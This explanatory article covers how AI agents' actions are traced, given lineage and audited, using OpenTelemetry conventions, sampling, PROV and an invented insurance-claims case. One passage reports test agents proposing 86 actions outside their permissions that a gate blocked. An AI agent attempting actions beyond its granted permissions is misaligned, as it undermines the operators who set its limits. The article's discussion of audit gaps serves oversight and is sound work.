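# Observability, lineage and audit for AI agents: what each records, and why people still check agents' decisions by hand

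## What is there to record when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as databases, payment systems or code runners. Companies that run agents usually collect plenty of operational data, such as how long each step took, what it cost and which calls failed. But an auditor, a regulator or a customer with a complaint wants to know which data and which rule led to a particular action, and on whose authority the agent took it.

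Companies often have trouble establishing what their AI agents did. According to IBM's *Observability in the agentic era*, gaps in what teams can see may leave them without a detailed, auditable record of how their agents behaved. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of a member of staff. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Nian and colleagues hold that, for most agents now in use, nobody could say with confidence what happened, whether the system complied with policy, or who was responsible. These claims are more judgement than measurement. IBM sells monitoring software, and Nian and colleagues based their evidence on security weaknesses they counted in open-source projects, not on any company's live system.

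### The agent loop

Agents differ a great deal in what they do and rather little in how they run. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the sequence inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. A user makes a request. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, combines the request with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and some facts about the environment, such as the current folder. The resulting text is the prompt.
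2. The harness sends the prompt to the language model, and the model generates a response. This is a model call.
3. The response is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, which names the tool and gives its parameters.
4. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the reply to the prompt.
5. The harness calls the model again with the longer prompt. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message in place of another tool call.

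A run is one pass through this whole process, from the request to the final result. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes. A run can also end because it reaches a limit on the number of cycles. Developers set this limit because, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) shows, the loop can keep triggering model and tool calls indefinitely without an effective one.

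The tool call that matters most to an outsider, such as a payment or a sent email, often comes near the end of a run. The agent's loop can handle an irreversible action with the same code as a lookup, without marking it as different. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a design for agents with physical tasks in which moving an object and asking the user a question are entries in one flat list of tools, and the loop has no special logic for either.

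Those few lines tell an investigator little about what a particular run did. With conventional software, an engineer can often work out how a program handled a given input by reading its code. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) ran three agent-based test applications 25 times each and found 22, 25 and 25 distinct paths. The prototype was small and the counts are only descriptive, but almost every run took a different path, so anyone who wants to know what happened in a run needs a record of it.

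The prompt is a poor archive of an agent's run, although it can serve as a rough history. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one plus the latest tool call and its reply. But a model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. OpenAI also lets customers opt into Zero Data Retention, under which it does not keep their data. A company that wants to know next year what information its agent was given today has to store that information deliberately.

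### An invented case: the claims agent

In an invented case, an insurer's AI agent reads a claim and looks up the customer's policy. It then retrieves version 3 of the insurer's settlement guideline, which sets a limit of 2,000 euros, and proposes a payment of 1,900 euros. A clerk sees a one-line summary of the proposal and approves it in a batch of 40. No software error occurs. Months later, somebody questions the payment. By then, the insurer has replaced version 3 with version 4, which has a limit of 1,500 euros.

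The agent reads the claim, looks up the policy and retrieves the guideline through tool calls, and each reply is added to the prompt. The model generates its proposal from that prompt, where the guideline's limit is text in a tool reply. Unless the standing instructions or another reply mention version 4, nothing in the prompt shows whether the guideline is current, and 1,900 euros is a reasonable figure under a limit of 2,000.

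Whether the payment was proper depends partly on which version applied that day. The payment was 400 euros over the limit in version 4 but 100 euros under the limit in version 3. Somebody has to establish which version the agent retrieved, which version applied at that moment, and whether the clerk had the authority to approve the payment and enough information to judge it. An insurer could keep the bank transfer, the agent's final message and a log of successful calls and still be unable to reconstruct any of this.

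### Decisions and actions

A language model produces text, so when Codex runs a command on somebody's computer, the model has written the command and the harness has executed it. We can therefore distinguish the agent's decision, which is its choice of what to do, from its action, which is the resulting change in the world.

The actions an agent proposes can differ widely from those that are carried out. Luo and Leon-Garcia placed software between their agents and the tools to refuse any action outside an agent's permissions. In 25 runs of a supply-chain application, they deliberately showed every agent every tool without widening its permissions. The agents proposed 86 actions that were out of bounds, and the software carried out none of them. (Luo and Leon-Garcia do not present this as a security test, and it would be a weak one.) A log of actions alone would contain no sign of the 86 attempts,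 while a log of the model's output alone would include them but not show whether they were carried out.

In the claims case, the decision is the proposal to pay 1,900 euros and the action is the payment, with the clerk's review in between. The entry in the payment system shows that the money was sent but omits the guideline behind the figure. A reader can't tell from the agent's proposal alone whether anyone paid it.

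The agent's final message is another thing to record. In Bolin's example, a run ends with a message that the model has added a file the user asked for. That message only describes the action, so an investigator would want to look at the file itself.

Usage varies on whether an action must change something outside the agent. Nian and colleagues include database queries and approvals among the actions an audit has to cover, although a query may change nothing outside the agent. This is reasonable because reading a customer's records can itself breach a rule. In the claims case, too, the step that most needs explaining is a lookup.

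### Observability, lineage and audit

Observability means inferring what a running system is doing from the data it emits. Engineers use it to check whether the system is working, mainly so they can find faults and control costs.

Lineage, or provenance, is the record of how an action and its effects depend on the agent's earlier steps and, through them, on the source data. A reader can use it to trace what a result depended on.

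An audit is an independent examination of records and activities against set criteria. The auditor checks whether anyone can prove to an outsider that an agent's action was proper.

Observability, lineage and audit come from different lines of work, and people who buy or build systems for agents easily confuse them. Observability comes from the daily work of keeping software running. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to a widely used set of tools for collecting observability data, describes the aim as understanding a system from the outside, without knowing its inner workings. The main unit is the trace, which for an agent is the timed record of one run; each step within the run is a span. In a typical example from IBM, an AI travel assistant's response times suddenly rise, and engineers go through logs, traces and dashboards to find out whether the cause is the model,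 an outside service or the agent's own inefficient tool calls. In the claims case, nothing prompts such a search, because the calls succeed, the run finishes and the dashboard shows no sign of trouble.

Lineage comes from data management. *PROV-Overview* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. For agents, lineage has to cover more than data. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) calls for a causal chain that starts with a person delegating a task and runs through the agent's planning, its data sources, the policies that applied and any approvals, up to the final action. For the disputed payment, the chain would lead from the transfer back to the clerk's approval, then to the proposal, and then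 to version 3 of the guideline.

Somebody still has to judge whether the payment was right by comparing it with a standard, and this is the auditor's work. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an *audit* as an independent review that assesses the adequacy of controls and ensures compliance with policies and procedures. The entry allows for both internal and external audits, but the auditor must be independent. NIST's *audit trail* entry requires a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct the events around a transaction from its inception to its result. An agent's record is auditable if someone independent of the operator can use it to establish what the agent did, on what basis and by whose authority.

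Nian and colleagues also distinguish auditing, a process people carry out after the event, from auditability, a property the system must already have when the run takes place. An insurer can commission an audit at any time, but if the payments it made in spring were not auditable then, it cannot make them auditable in the autumn.

### Checking before an action and auditing after it

The clerk who approves an agent's payment is applying what accountants call a preventive control, and the auditor who examines it months later is applying a detective control. Graduate School USA's *Preventive and Detective Controls in Federal Award Compliance* explains that preventive controls aim to stop an error before it occurs, while detective controls find it afterwards through audits, reviews or supervision. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook of the US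 government's audit office, emphasises prevention. An insurer may be able to reclaim 400 euros, but the case for prevention is strongest when an agent does something nobody can reverse, such as sending an email.

Luo and Leon-Garcia break a human review into four steps: the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision and resumes according to the reviewer's answer. They know of no commonly adopted protocol for any of this, including how much context the reviewer should see. The software could show one line of text or the full claim file and still follow these steps. Human verification means any check by a person of an agent's output or proposed action, from a careful reading to a click, so the often-quoted figure that people verify 69% of agentic AI decisions may include cursory checks.

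Software can do some of the checking. Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it executes and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible when a model call can take seconds. The developers ran this small test themselves, and it is better evidence that checking before the action is practical than of how much the program would catch in an insurer's office. Such a program applies the rules people give it, so if nobody had updated its payment limit from 2,000 to 1,500 euros, it would have let the 1,900-euro payment through.

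Nian and colleagues argue that a company with good checks in advance still needs audits, because a blocked action calls for an explanation, an allowed one calls for a trace, and when a person overrides the system, somebody may later need to know who did so. Their program records each call and verdict as it happens, in a tamper-evident form that lets anyone who verifies the record detect later alterations. The best time to collect evidence is during the check, because an auditor who arrives afterwards has only the records that survive and cannot add details the system never captured.

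This also applies to the human check. In the tests by Luo and Leon-Garcia, a script approved every request for review so that the runs could finish unattended, and those approvals are labelled as automatic in the logs. The insurer's log may contain 40 approvals under the clerk's name. Unless the system also stored the one-line summary and the time the clerk spent on the batch, the auditor cannot tell from the log whether the clerk considered the 1,900 euros or just approved everything in the queue.

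## What does an observability tool record?

An observability tool can store only the data that other software sends it. Engineers choose where in the system to record data, which details to include and how much of the data to keep, usually with debugging in mind. The insurer's evidence about the 1,900-euro payment depends on those choices.

### Spans and where they come from

When a run begins, the tracing software gives it an identifier and opens a first span, which stays open until the run ends. Each later step gets its own span with the same identifier, a start time, an end time and a pointer to its parent, the span that started it. A tool can follow these pointers to draw the run as a tree. The example in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* has a span for the whole agent run at the top and a child span for each model call and tool call. Each span also has attributes, such as the name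 of the model or the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, which providers usually charge for).

Instrumentation is the code that creates spans. Engineers often put it in the framework, the library on which developers build an agent. There it runs inside the agent loop and can record every model call and tool call in order. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* notes that some frameworks come with instrumentation and others rely on outside tools. Adding it to a new framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), because engineers have to find places to attach the code, match the framework's operations to standard names, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. Among finished products, Microsoft's VS Code Copilot emits traces,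 while OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics.

A company can also record data at a gateway, a server through which it routes its agents' calls to models. Wang (2026), writing in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* for a company that sells a gateway, explains that a gateway can record models, response times, token counts and costs without separate work by every application team. But it misses calls that bypass it, as well as any planning, retrieval or tool call that happens inside the agent's own software. If the claims agent looked up the guideline locally, a gateway would record the model call after the lookup but not the lookup.

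The operating system is another possible place to record an agent's activity, because it handles the files the agent opens and the network connections it makes, whatever framework the developers used. But these records don't help much with the insurer's question, because an entry might show a connection to the payment server without showing that the agent was proposing to settle a claim.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions ask for

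Tools can read each other's traces only if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions provide a shared vocabulary and assign each attribute a requirement level. The table summarises the levels in *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| Attribute | Type of span | Requirement level |
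|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | Agent, retrieval, tool | Required |
| Type of error | Agent, retrieval, tool | Required if the operation ended in an error |
| Agent's name and version | Agent | Required when available |
| Model requested | Agent, retrieval | Required if available |
| Identifier of the data source | Agent, retrieval | Required when applicable |
| Model that responded, token counts, reason the model stopped | Agent | Recommended |
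| Tool name | Tool | Recommended |
| Standing instructions, messages to and from the model, tool definitions | Agent | Opt-in |
| Parameters and result of the call | Tool | Opt-in |
| Search query and documents retrieved | Retrieval | Opt-in |

Latency needs no attribute, because a tool can work it out from the start and end times.

The opt-in rows contain most of what an auditor would want to read about the claims run. OpenTelemetry tells developers of instrumentation not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, but to let users switch this on. In VS Code Copilot, for example, a user has to change a setting before the traces include prompts and tool parameters. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that the text is often sensitive, that it is often long and therefore expensive to store, and that regulations may restrict where a company keeps it. A company may also want to let fewer people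 see customers' data than response times.

OpenTelemetry describes two ways to record the content for companies that want it. They can put it on the spans, which suits testing environments and others where the volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it. For live systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span.

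Even with every option switched on in the claims case, the list of documents the agent retrieved may not show which version of the settlement guideline was among them. The conventions call for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document. They include an attribute for the agent's version but don't call for the document's version. If the insurer uses the same identifier for every edition of the guideline, the list looks the same for version 3 and version 4. An investigator would then have to find the 2,000-euro limit in the stored text of the tool's reply.

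The vocabulary is also unfinished. Every attribute in the table has the status "Development" except the error type, which OpenTelemetry classes as stable. Greptime (2026), a vendor, lists changes to the AI conventions in five successive releases. One replaced the attribute for the model's provider, another added retrieval spans, and a third changed the naming rule for tool-call spans. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to their own repository and no longer maintains the old pages, on which the table is based (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang found no official release in the new repository by 21 August 2026.

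These changes affect anyone who searches old traces. OpenTelemetry asks older instrumentation to keep its existing names unless a user opts in to the newer ones, so one company's agents may use both sets of names at once. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, warns that after an update changes a name, a dashboard that filters on the old one can lose part of its data without showing an error. An auditor who searches by the old name could miss records in the same way.

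### The claims run as a trace

With default settings and instrumentation in the framework, the claims run might produce the trace below. The figures are invented.

| No. | Span | Parent | Duration | Selected attributes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent run: claims agent | None | 8.0 s | Agent version 2.3 | None |
| 2 | Model call | 1 | 1.2 s | 1,700 tokens in, 40 out | None |
| 3 | Tool call: read claim | 1 | 0.2 s | Tool name | None |
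| 4 | Model call | 1 | 1.3 s | 2,600 tokens in, 35 out | None |
| 5 | Tool call: look up policy | 1 | 0.3 s | Tool name | None |
| 6 | Model call | 1 | 1.4 s | 3,200 tokens in, 45 out | None |
| 7 | Tool call: get guideline | 1 | 0.4 s | Tool name | None |
| 8 | Retrieval | 7 | 0.3 s | Data source: settlement guidelines | None |
| 9 | Model call | 1 | 2.1 s | 5,600 tokens in, 160 out | None |
| 10 | Tool call: submit proposal | 1 | 0.1 s | Tool name | None |
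| 11 | Model call | 1 | 0.9 s | 5,800 tokens in, 60 out | None |

Every span counts as a success. An engineer can see at once that the model calls took most of the eight seconds and that the prompt kept growing. It grew by 2,400 tokens between spans 6 and 9, so an investigator could guess that the guideline tool returned a long text. The trace doesn't include that text, the version number or the sum of 1,900 euros.

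In this vocabulary, an error means that an operation failed, for example because a server took too long to answer. Honeycomb, another observability vendor, tells developers to pass a tool call's error status up to the parent span, which makes a failure deep inside a run easier to notice. Retrieving an outdated guideline isn't recorded as an error, because the lookup itself works. Snowflake, a data company preparing its own product for monitoring agents, also says that an agent can complete a request without an error and still retrieve the wrong information.

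The conventions do provide a standard place to record scores for an answer's quality. Wang points out that OpenTelemetry only carries the score, and another program or a person has to produce it. A program that compared the proposal with version 3 of the guideline would probably score it well.

The table also ends before the clerk's approval and the bank transfer, which take place in other systems. Both steps would appear in the same trace only if the insurer had instrumented those systems and the agent's software had passed them the trace identifier. Even then, the standard attributes for agent, retrieval and tool spans don't include one for the person who approved an action, so the insurer would have to define it.

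### Sampling

Snowflake, which sells a product in this area, says that agents' traces are longer than those of traditional applications, with more and larger spans, and that teams often sample or drop data to control costs. The claim about length is plausible, since each cycle of the agent loop adds at least one model call to the trace.

Trace sampling means keeping only a fraction of traces, and OpenTelemetry gives a two-line setting that keeps 10%. This is often enough for debugging. If a slow database delays thousands of runs, a tenth of them will show the problem. Grafana's *Sampling* acknowledges that sampled data gives an incomplete picture of a system but recommends it for understanding aggregate performance and how services depend on each other. A dispute concerns one particular run, and sampling may have discarded its trace.

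If the insurer keeps a random 10% of traces, there is a 10% chance that it kept the trace of the disputed run. If customers dispute ten payments, the insurer can expect to find one of the ten traces, and the chance that it finds none is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The odds are much worse if several systems sample independently. Suppose that the claims agent, the approval system and the payment system each keep 10% of their spans and each makes a separate random choice. The chance that all three parts of a run survive is:

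0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The chance that at least one of the three parts survives is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Out of 1,000 runs, the insurer would have, on average, one complete trace, 270 incomplete ones and nothing for the other 729. An investigator who found the payment would usually find no record of the proposal or the approval.

Engineers can avoid this by having the first system decide whether to keep the trace and pass that decision along with the trace identifier. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends this method, called parent-based sampling, as the default for most deployments. Each service that receives a request follows the sender's decision, and makes its own only if the request comes without one. In the claims case, the agent's software would keep one trace in ten, and the approval and payment systems would keep their parts of those same traces.

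The one-in-a-thousand figure assumes that the choices are independent. OpenTelemetry's common ratio sampler is deterministic and bases its choice on the trace identifier, so systems that share the identifier and use the same sampler at the same rate should make the same choice. Independent choices are more likely where different teams or vendors have set up different samplers. Either way, nine out of ten disputed runs still have no trace.

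Keeping every run that involves a payment is difficult because the sampler may have to decide which runs to keep before any payment appears. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling* gives a sample rule, combined with parent-based sampling, that always keeps spans with "payment" or "checkout" in their names. This works when the first span has such a name, but the claims run starts with a span named after the agent, and the sampler may already have dropped the trace by the time the payment is made. Uptrace also warns that names change between versions of the instrumentation.

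Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after most or all of its spans have arrived. Engineers often use it to keep runs that were slow or ended in an error, and a rule like that would discard the claims run. They could instead write a rule to keep every run with a payment, as long as the payment's span is part of the trace. According to OpenTelemetry, however, tail sampling can require dozens or even hundreds of machines, and a sampler that can't keep up may have to switch to a simpler method. The insurer could then lose payment traces on its busiest days.

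### Retention, editing and missing text

A trace kept after sampling must also be stored until someone needs it. Engineers tend to investigate faults soon after they occur, so they have little reason to pay for storing older traces. In the claims case, the question about the payment comes months later. Dynatrace's *The rise of agentic AI part 7*, a product announcement from an observability vendor, acknowledges that default retention periods can be too short for regulators' needs. Dynatrace offers to keep AI-related records for up to ten years if the customer configures it.

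Software can also change the data on its way to the store. OpenTelemetry's conventions let a company add a hook, a piece of its own code that can modify the instructions and messages before the instrumentation records them. Honeycomb describes a similar step for renaming attributes. A company may have good reason to change the data, such as removing a customer's bank details. But the conventions don't require the hook to record what it changed, so an outsider can't tell whether the stored prompt is the one the model received. Outsiders face the same problem if the operator's staff can edit stored traces, unless the store is tamper-evident.

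A trace may also contain only part of a long text, because a prompt may exceed the size that an observability tool accepts, and the conventions allow instrumentation to shorten individual messages. An engineer who wants to know why a reply was badly formatted may need only its first lines. But if the insurer's tool cut the guideline after the first page and the payment limit was on the second, the trace would not include the limit.

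Storing the full text elsewhere avoids the size limit. The hook is supposed to run whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so the insurer could archive every prompt while keeping only a tenth of its traces. However, the design puts the reference to the archived text on the span, so the reference is lost when the span is dropped. For those nine-tenths of runs, the insurer would need its own way to find the right text, such as an index by claim number. OpenTelemetry also still lists a common format for these references as work to be done.

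### Is a full trace already an audit trail?

Some vendors equate observability with an audit trail, or nearly do. Dynatrace's *Getting started with AI agent observability* says that companies can "track every input, reasoning step and output for a complete audit trail". It also says they can get full data lineage from prompt to response, including interactions between agents and with other systems.

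A trace with all its content would come close to meeting NIST's definition of an audit trail. For the claims run, it would contain the text of version 3 and the proposal to pay 1,900 euros. But Dynatrace is describing what a company can record with its product. A company that relies on the conventions' defaults and 10% sampling would keep a trace of only one run in ten, and that trace would contain only the bare table of spans above.

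For the claim to hold, the insurer would have to change at least the following:

1. It would have to switch on the capture of instructions, messages, tool parameters, tool results and retrieved documents, and switch off truncation or archive the full text separately.
2. It would have to keep every run that could lead to a payment, and make sure that no later system dropped its part.
3. The retention period would have to cover the time in which a customer or regulator might still ask about the payment.
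4. Staff should not be able to alter stored traces undetected, and any redaction before storage would need a note of what the software removed.
5. The approval and payment systems would need instrumentation too, and the agent's software would have to pass them the trace identifier.

The fifth item takes development work more than a change of settings. The first is expensive and creates a large store of customers' personal data, which is why OpenTelemetry leaves content capture off by default. A company could reasonably do all this for an agent that handles payments but not for one that answers questions about opening hours.

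Wang also sells into this market but is more cautious than Dynatrace. He writes that the conventions cover only what the instrumentation can observe and do not expose a model's private reasoning, so "every reasoning step" is an overstatement. The trace also lacks facts from outside the run. Even with all five changes, it would show that the agent retrieved version 3 but not when version 4 replaced it. The insurer may have that date in its document system, but the standard attributes don't link that system to the trace.

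## What does lineage record that a trace does not?

The trace of the claims run lists the agent's steps in order. To find out what the 1,900-euro payment depended on, an investigator needs the links between the payment, the documents behind it and the people who allowed it, including links to systems the trace doesn't cover.

Database engineers have long dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Suppose the insurer's monthly report shows 84,000 euros in total storm payments, and somebody doubts it. The rows that contributed to the total are its lineage, and a database can store them or work them out from the query. The same idea applies when data passes through a series of programs. OpenLineage, an open standard for data pipelines, describes each run of a job together with the datasets it read and wrote, so an engineer can follow a faulty figure back through the jobs that produced it.

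Lineage that tracks only whole datasets is too coarse for a dispute. A record that the claims agent reads from the guideline store and writes to the payments table would be true of every payment the agent proposed, but the insurer has to account for one payment and one version of one document.

### The PROV vocabulary

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a general vocabulary that is fine enough for this. It has three basic types:

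- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An activity occurs over a period of time and acts on entities or with them. Editing a file is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. This is wider than an AI agent. The clerk and the insurer are also agents in this sense.

Because an entity has fixed aspects, one object can correspond to several entities. In W3C's example, a car in Boston may be a different entity from the same car in Cambridge. Versions 3 and 4 of the settlement guideline are likewise two entities, even if people call both "the guideline". Each version needs its own identifier, as in a trace.

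Relations connect the three types. The table gives the ones that the claims case needs most.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Used | An activity began to make use of an entity | The model call used the prompt |
| Was generated by | An activity finished producing a new entity | The proposal was generated by the model call |
| Was derived from | One entity resulted from changing another or building on it | The one-line summary was derived from the proposal |
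| Acted on behalf of | One agent carried out an activity for another | The clerk acted on behalf of the insurer |

The last relation records delegation, in which the party that delegates keeps some of the responsibility. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them have some responsibility, but the record doesn't specify how much each has. For the same reason, a link from the clerk to the insurer wouldn't show whether the clerk had the authority to approve 1,900 euros.

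PROV can also record the rule. A record that connects an agent to an activity can name a plan, the steps the agent intended to follow. W3C illustrates this with its own publishing process and describes the result as a record it could keep for auditors. The insurer could attach its settlement guideline to a claim decision as a plan.

### Order in time and dependence

In the claims trace, all three tool calls point to the agent run as their parent. These pointers don't show which replies went into which later steps. A reader can guess, because this agent puts every reply into one growing prompt. Guessing is harder if the agent shortens its history, works on several things at once or hands part of the job to another agent.

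In PROV, timestamps are optional and relations are the core of the record. A lineage graph could link the payment to version 3 without timestamps, though an auditor would want them too.

Alnasir's *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) points out that a record of task B following task A doesn't explain why the system chose B over C. It argues that the record needs at least the model's version and input, the decision rule or threshold, and the branch taken. If the model's output is a probability, the record may also need its confidence. For example, a claims agent might pay small claims and refer large ones to a person. To explain a payment, the insurer would need the threshold as well as the order of the steps.

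Vendors of lineage tools make a similar distinction. Atlan's *AI agent observability* says a trace can show that an agent called a tool and returned an answer, but usually can't show whether the data behind the answer came from a trusted source or was up to date. Atlan sells lineage tools, so it has an interest in finding traces insufficient. However, the OpenTelemetry conventions support it on this point, since they identify the data source but don't cover its history. Atlan itself offers lineage only "where available".

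### PROV-AGENT

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended PROV to AI agents that take part in scientific work. They had noticed that some agent frameworks record prompts and replies but keep them apart from the rest of the workflow, so a scientist could read what the model wrote but not follow its effect on later results.

In PROV-AGENT, an AI agent is one kind of PROV agent. Each model call is an activity that uses a prompt and generates a response, and each tool execution is an activity that may depend on one or more model calls. Prompts, responses and the agent's decisions are entities, like sensor readings or simulation results. This puts the agent's work in the same graph as ordinary computing tasks, so a decision can be an input to a simulation, and the simulation's output can be an input to the next decision.

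Souza and colleagues built the recording software on Flowcept, an existing open-source system. A developer adds a one-line marker above a tool's code, and Flowcept then records the tool's inputs and outputs each time it runs. A wrapper around the language model records the prompt, the response and details such as the model's name and settings. If a developer leaves a tool unmarked and nothing else records it, the tool will be missing from the graph. The software records only an identifier and a name for the agent, although the data model can hold more, including the versions of the agent's model and tools.

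The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The printer builds a part layer by layer, and sensors collect data on each layer. A physics model on a supercomputer uses the data to predict what would happen under different settings for the coming layers, and another program scores the options. An agent then asks GPT-4o to pick one, giving it the scores, its previous decisions and guidance from the user. Because each decision feeds into the next and a print can have thousands of layers, one bad early choice could affect much of the part.

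Suppose a scientist wants to know where a decision came from. The query starts at the decision and goes to the tool execution that generated it, then to what the tool used: the scores, the physics model's result and the decision for the previous layer. The scores and the result lead back through the two programs to the layer's sensor data and the experiment's settings. The previous decision has its own lineage, so the search repeats, layer by layer, until it reaches the first sensor reading. For a decision on layer 500, the search would cover 500 sets of sensor data.

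This is a backward query, which looks for the sources of a result. A forward query starts from a source or a decision and looks for everything that depended on it. Souza and colleagues use forward queries to find how a decision influenced later layers. When data is faulty, they query backward to find the origin of the fault and forward to find the results it affected. Other queries retrieve the options available to the agent at a given layer, or the prompt and response behind a surprising choice.

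Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The demonstration shows that the graph can hold the necessary links and that a user can follow them. Souza and colleagues give no figures for how much the recording slows the work, what share of the real dependencies it captures, or whether scientists find faults faster with it. In the example of a surprising choice, they also assume that somebody has already spotted the error. An insurer would want at least the first two figures before relying on such a system for payments.

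Alnasir regards PROV-AGENT as one concrete step but notes that it is mainly for agents built on large general-purpose models. Many models that make decisions have no prompt or reply to record. If the insurer also used a statistical model to score claims for fraud, the record would need the score and the cut-off used to decide what happened to the claim.

### The claims run as a lineage graph

A lineage graph for the disputed payment might contain these links, starting from the money:

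1. The payment step generated the transfer. It used the clerk's approval and the agent's proposal.
2. The clerk's review generated the approval. It used the one-line summary, and the clerk acted on behalf of the insurer.
3. The summary derives from the proposal.
4. A model call generated the proposal. It used a prompt that contained the claim, the policy and version 3 of the guideline.
5. Version 4 of the guideline is a revision of version 3 and replaced it on a recorded date.

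The first four links come from the agent, approval and payment systems. The fifth comes from the insurer's document system, which is outside the trace. The two parts of the graph connect only if both use the same identifier for version 3.

PROV has a relation called invalidation for the end of an entity's life. Under W3C's definition, nobody can use an entity after its invalidation, but an agent can easily retrieve an old guideline that is still on the server. In W3C's own example of an expired offer, the voucher may still exist after the offer ends. The insurer could likewise record two entities for version 3, one for its text and one for the rule in force. The rule's entity ends when version 4 takes effect, while the text remains available to any agent that looks for it.

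Suppose version 4 took effect on 1 March and the agent retrieved version 3 on 3 March. A backward query from the transfer would reach a guideline that the insurer had withdrawn two days before the agent retrieved it. If the agent had retrieved it on 27 February, the same query would show that the payment was within the limit in force at the time.

The insurer will also want to know how many other payments have the same problem. A forward query starts from the text of version 3, finds every model call that used it after 1 March, and follows each call to the resulting proposals, approvals and transfers. In this invented case, it might return 52 payments, 9 of them above the new limit of 1,500 euros.

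If the insurer stored the full content of every run, it might find some of these payments by searching each run's trace for "version 3" and then looking up the claims in the payment system. But suppose that in February the agent saved the note "Storm claims: limit 2,000 euros" to its long-term memory, and in March it reads the note without opening the guideline. The March trace contains the note but doesn't mention version 3, so the search misses that payment. A lineage graph would include the payment if the software recorded where the note came from.

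### Why agent memory loses its sources

Agents that keep notes from one run to the next often lack such a record. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that 153 of the 435 works they classified (35%) address provenance, but that this work is "dominated by static logging". A static log can show when an agent saved a note, but it doesn't maintain the links needed to find or remove everything that depends on that note.

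The 35% is a rough figure. Ding and colleagues call their counts scoping estimates, not a census. Two coders separately labelled a sample of the works and agreed only moderately well on categories such as this one (0.74). The team also deliberately favoured topics related to governance in its searches, so the share in the field as a whole may be lower. And since a work counts if it touches on provenance at all, the figure doesn't show how many agents in companies have usable lineage.

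Even if the software records a source for every note, it can lose those links when it summarises old notes or merges similar ones. Many systems do this because agents accumulate more notes than they can use. Suppose the claims agent has one note with the 2,000-euro limit from version 3 and another, from a manager's email, saying that storm claims need photographs. The software merges them into "Pay storm claims with photographs up to 2,000 euros" and deletes the originals. The new note lists its creation date and the summarising program as its author, but not its sources. When the insurer withdraws version 3, no link shows that the limit in the new note came from it.

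The software could list every original note as a source of the summary, but if the summary merges 200 notes, an investigator can't tell which of them supplied the limit. A more useful record would link each statement in the summary to its own source. The software has to record these links while it merges the notes, because the information is lost afterwards.

The loss also makes errors harder to correct. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment by Kwon (2026) in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion without its source did worse than an empty memory. An unsourced note about the limit gives an agent an answer it can't check, whereas an agent with no note has to look the limit up. Kwon found that storing the source first fixed the problem. Other designs in the survey keep the original evidence and derive facts from it only after a check. They need more storage and run more slowly,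 but no benchmark has yet measured by how much.

The same difficulty arises when a customer asks the insurer to erase her details. The insurer has to find the summaries and saved notes that contain them as well as the original record. One method that Ding and colleagues describe withdraws everything derived from a deleted source until the system has rechecked that material. The method relies on a complete record of what derives from what, so it can't find a summary that has no record of its sources.

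### Availability and influence

The main limit of lineage is that a document can be in the model's prompt without affecting the decision. W3C explains the general problem with a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a picture, but most people wouldn't say that the picture derives from that paint. For an entity to derive from a source, some activity must have used the source and generated the entity, and the source must also have influenced the entity. W3C doesn't specify how to establish that influence.

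With a language model, it is particularly hard to tell whether an input affected the output. The proposal of 1,900 euros may reflect the limit in version 3 of the guideline, which was in the prompt. It may equally be the amount on the customer's repair invoice, in which case the model might have proposed the same sum without any guideline. The lineage graph would be identical in both cases. The printing example has the same weakness, because the backward query returns every score the agent received, including any that did not affect the model's output. Somebody would have to test the agent to find out whether the guideline made a difference, for instance by running it again with the guideline changed.

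The safer choice for the insurer would therefore be to record that the model call used version 3, and to use "was derived from" only when there is further evidence. Software that adds a "was derived from" link for every document in the prompt is recording guesses as if they were findings.

Lineage is better at ruling out influence. By W3C's definition, an entity can't have affected an activity before the activity began to use it. If version 4 appears nowhere upstream of the proposal and the record is complete, the agent didn't have the current limit when it proposed the payment. This is often the more useful fact in a dispute, but Souza and colleagues didn't measure how complete the record was.

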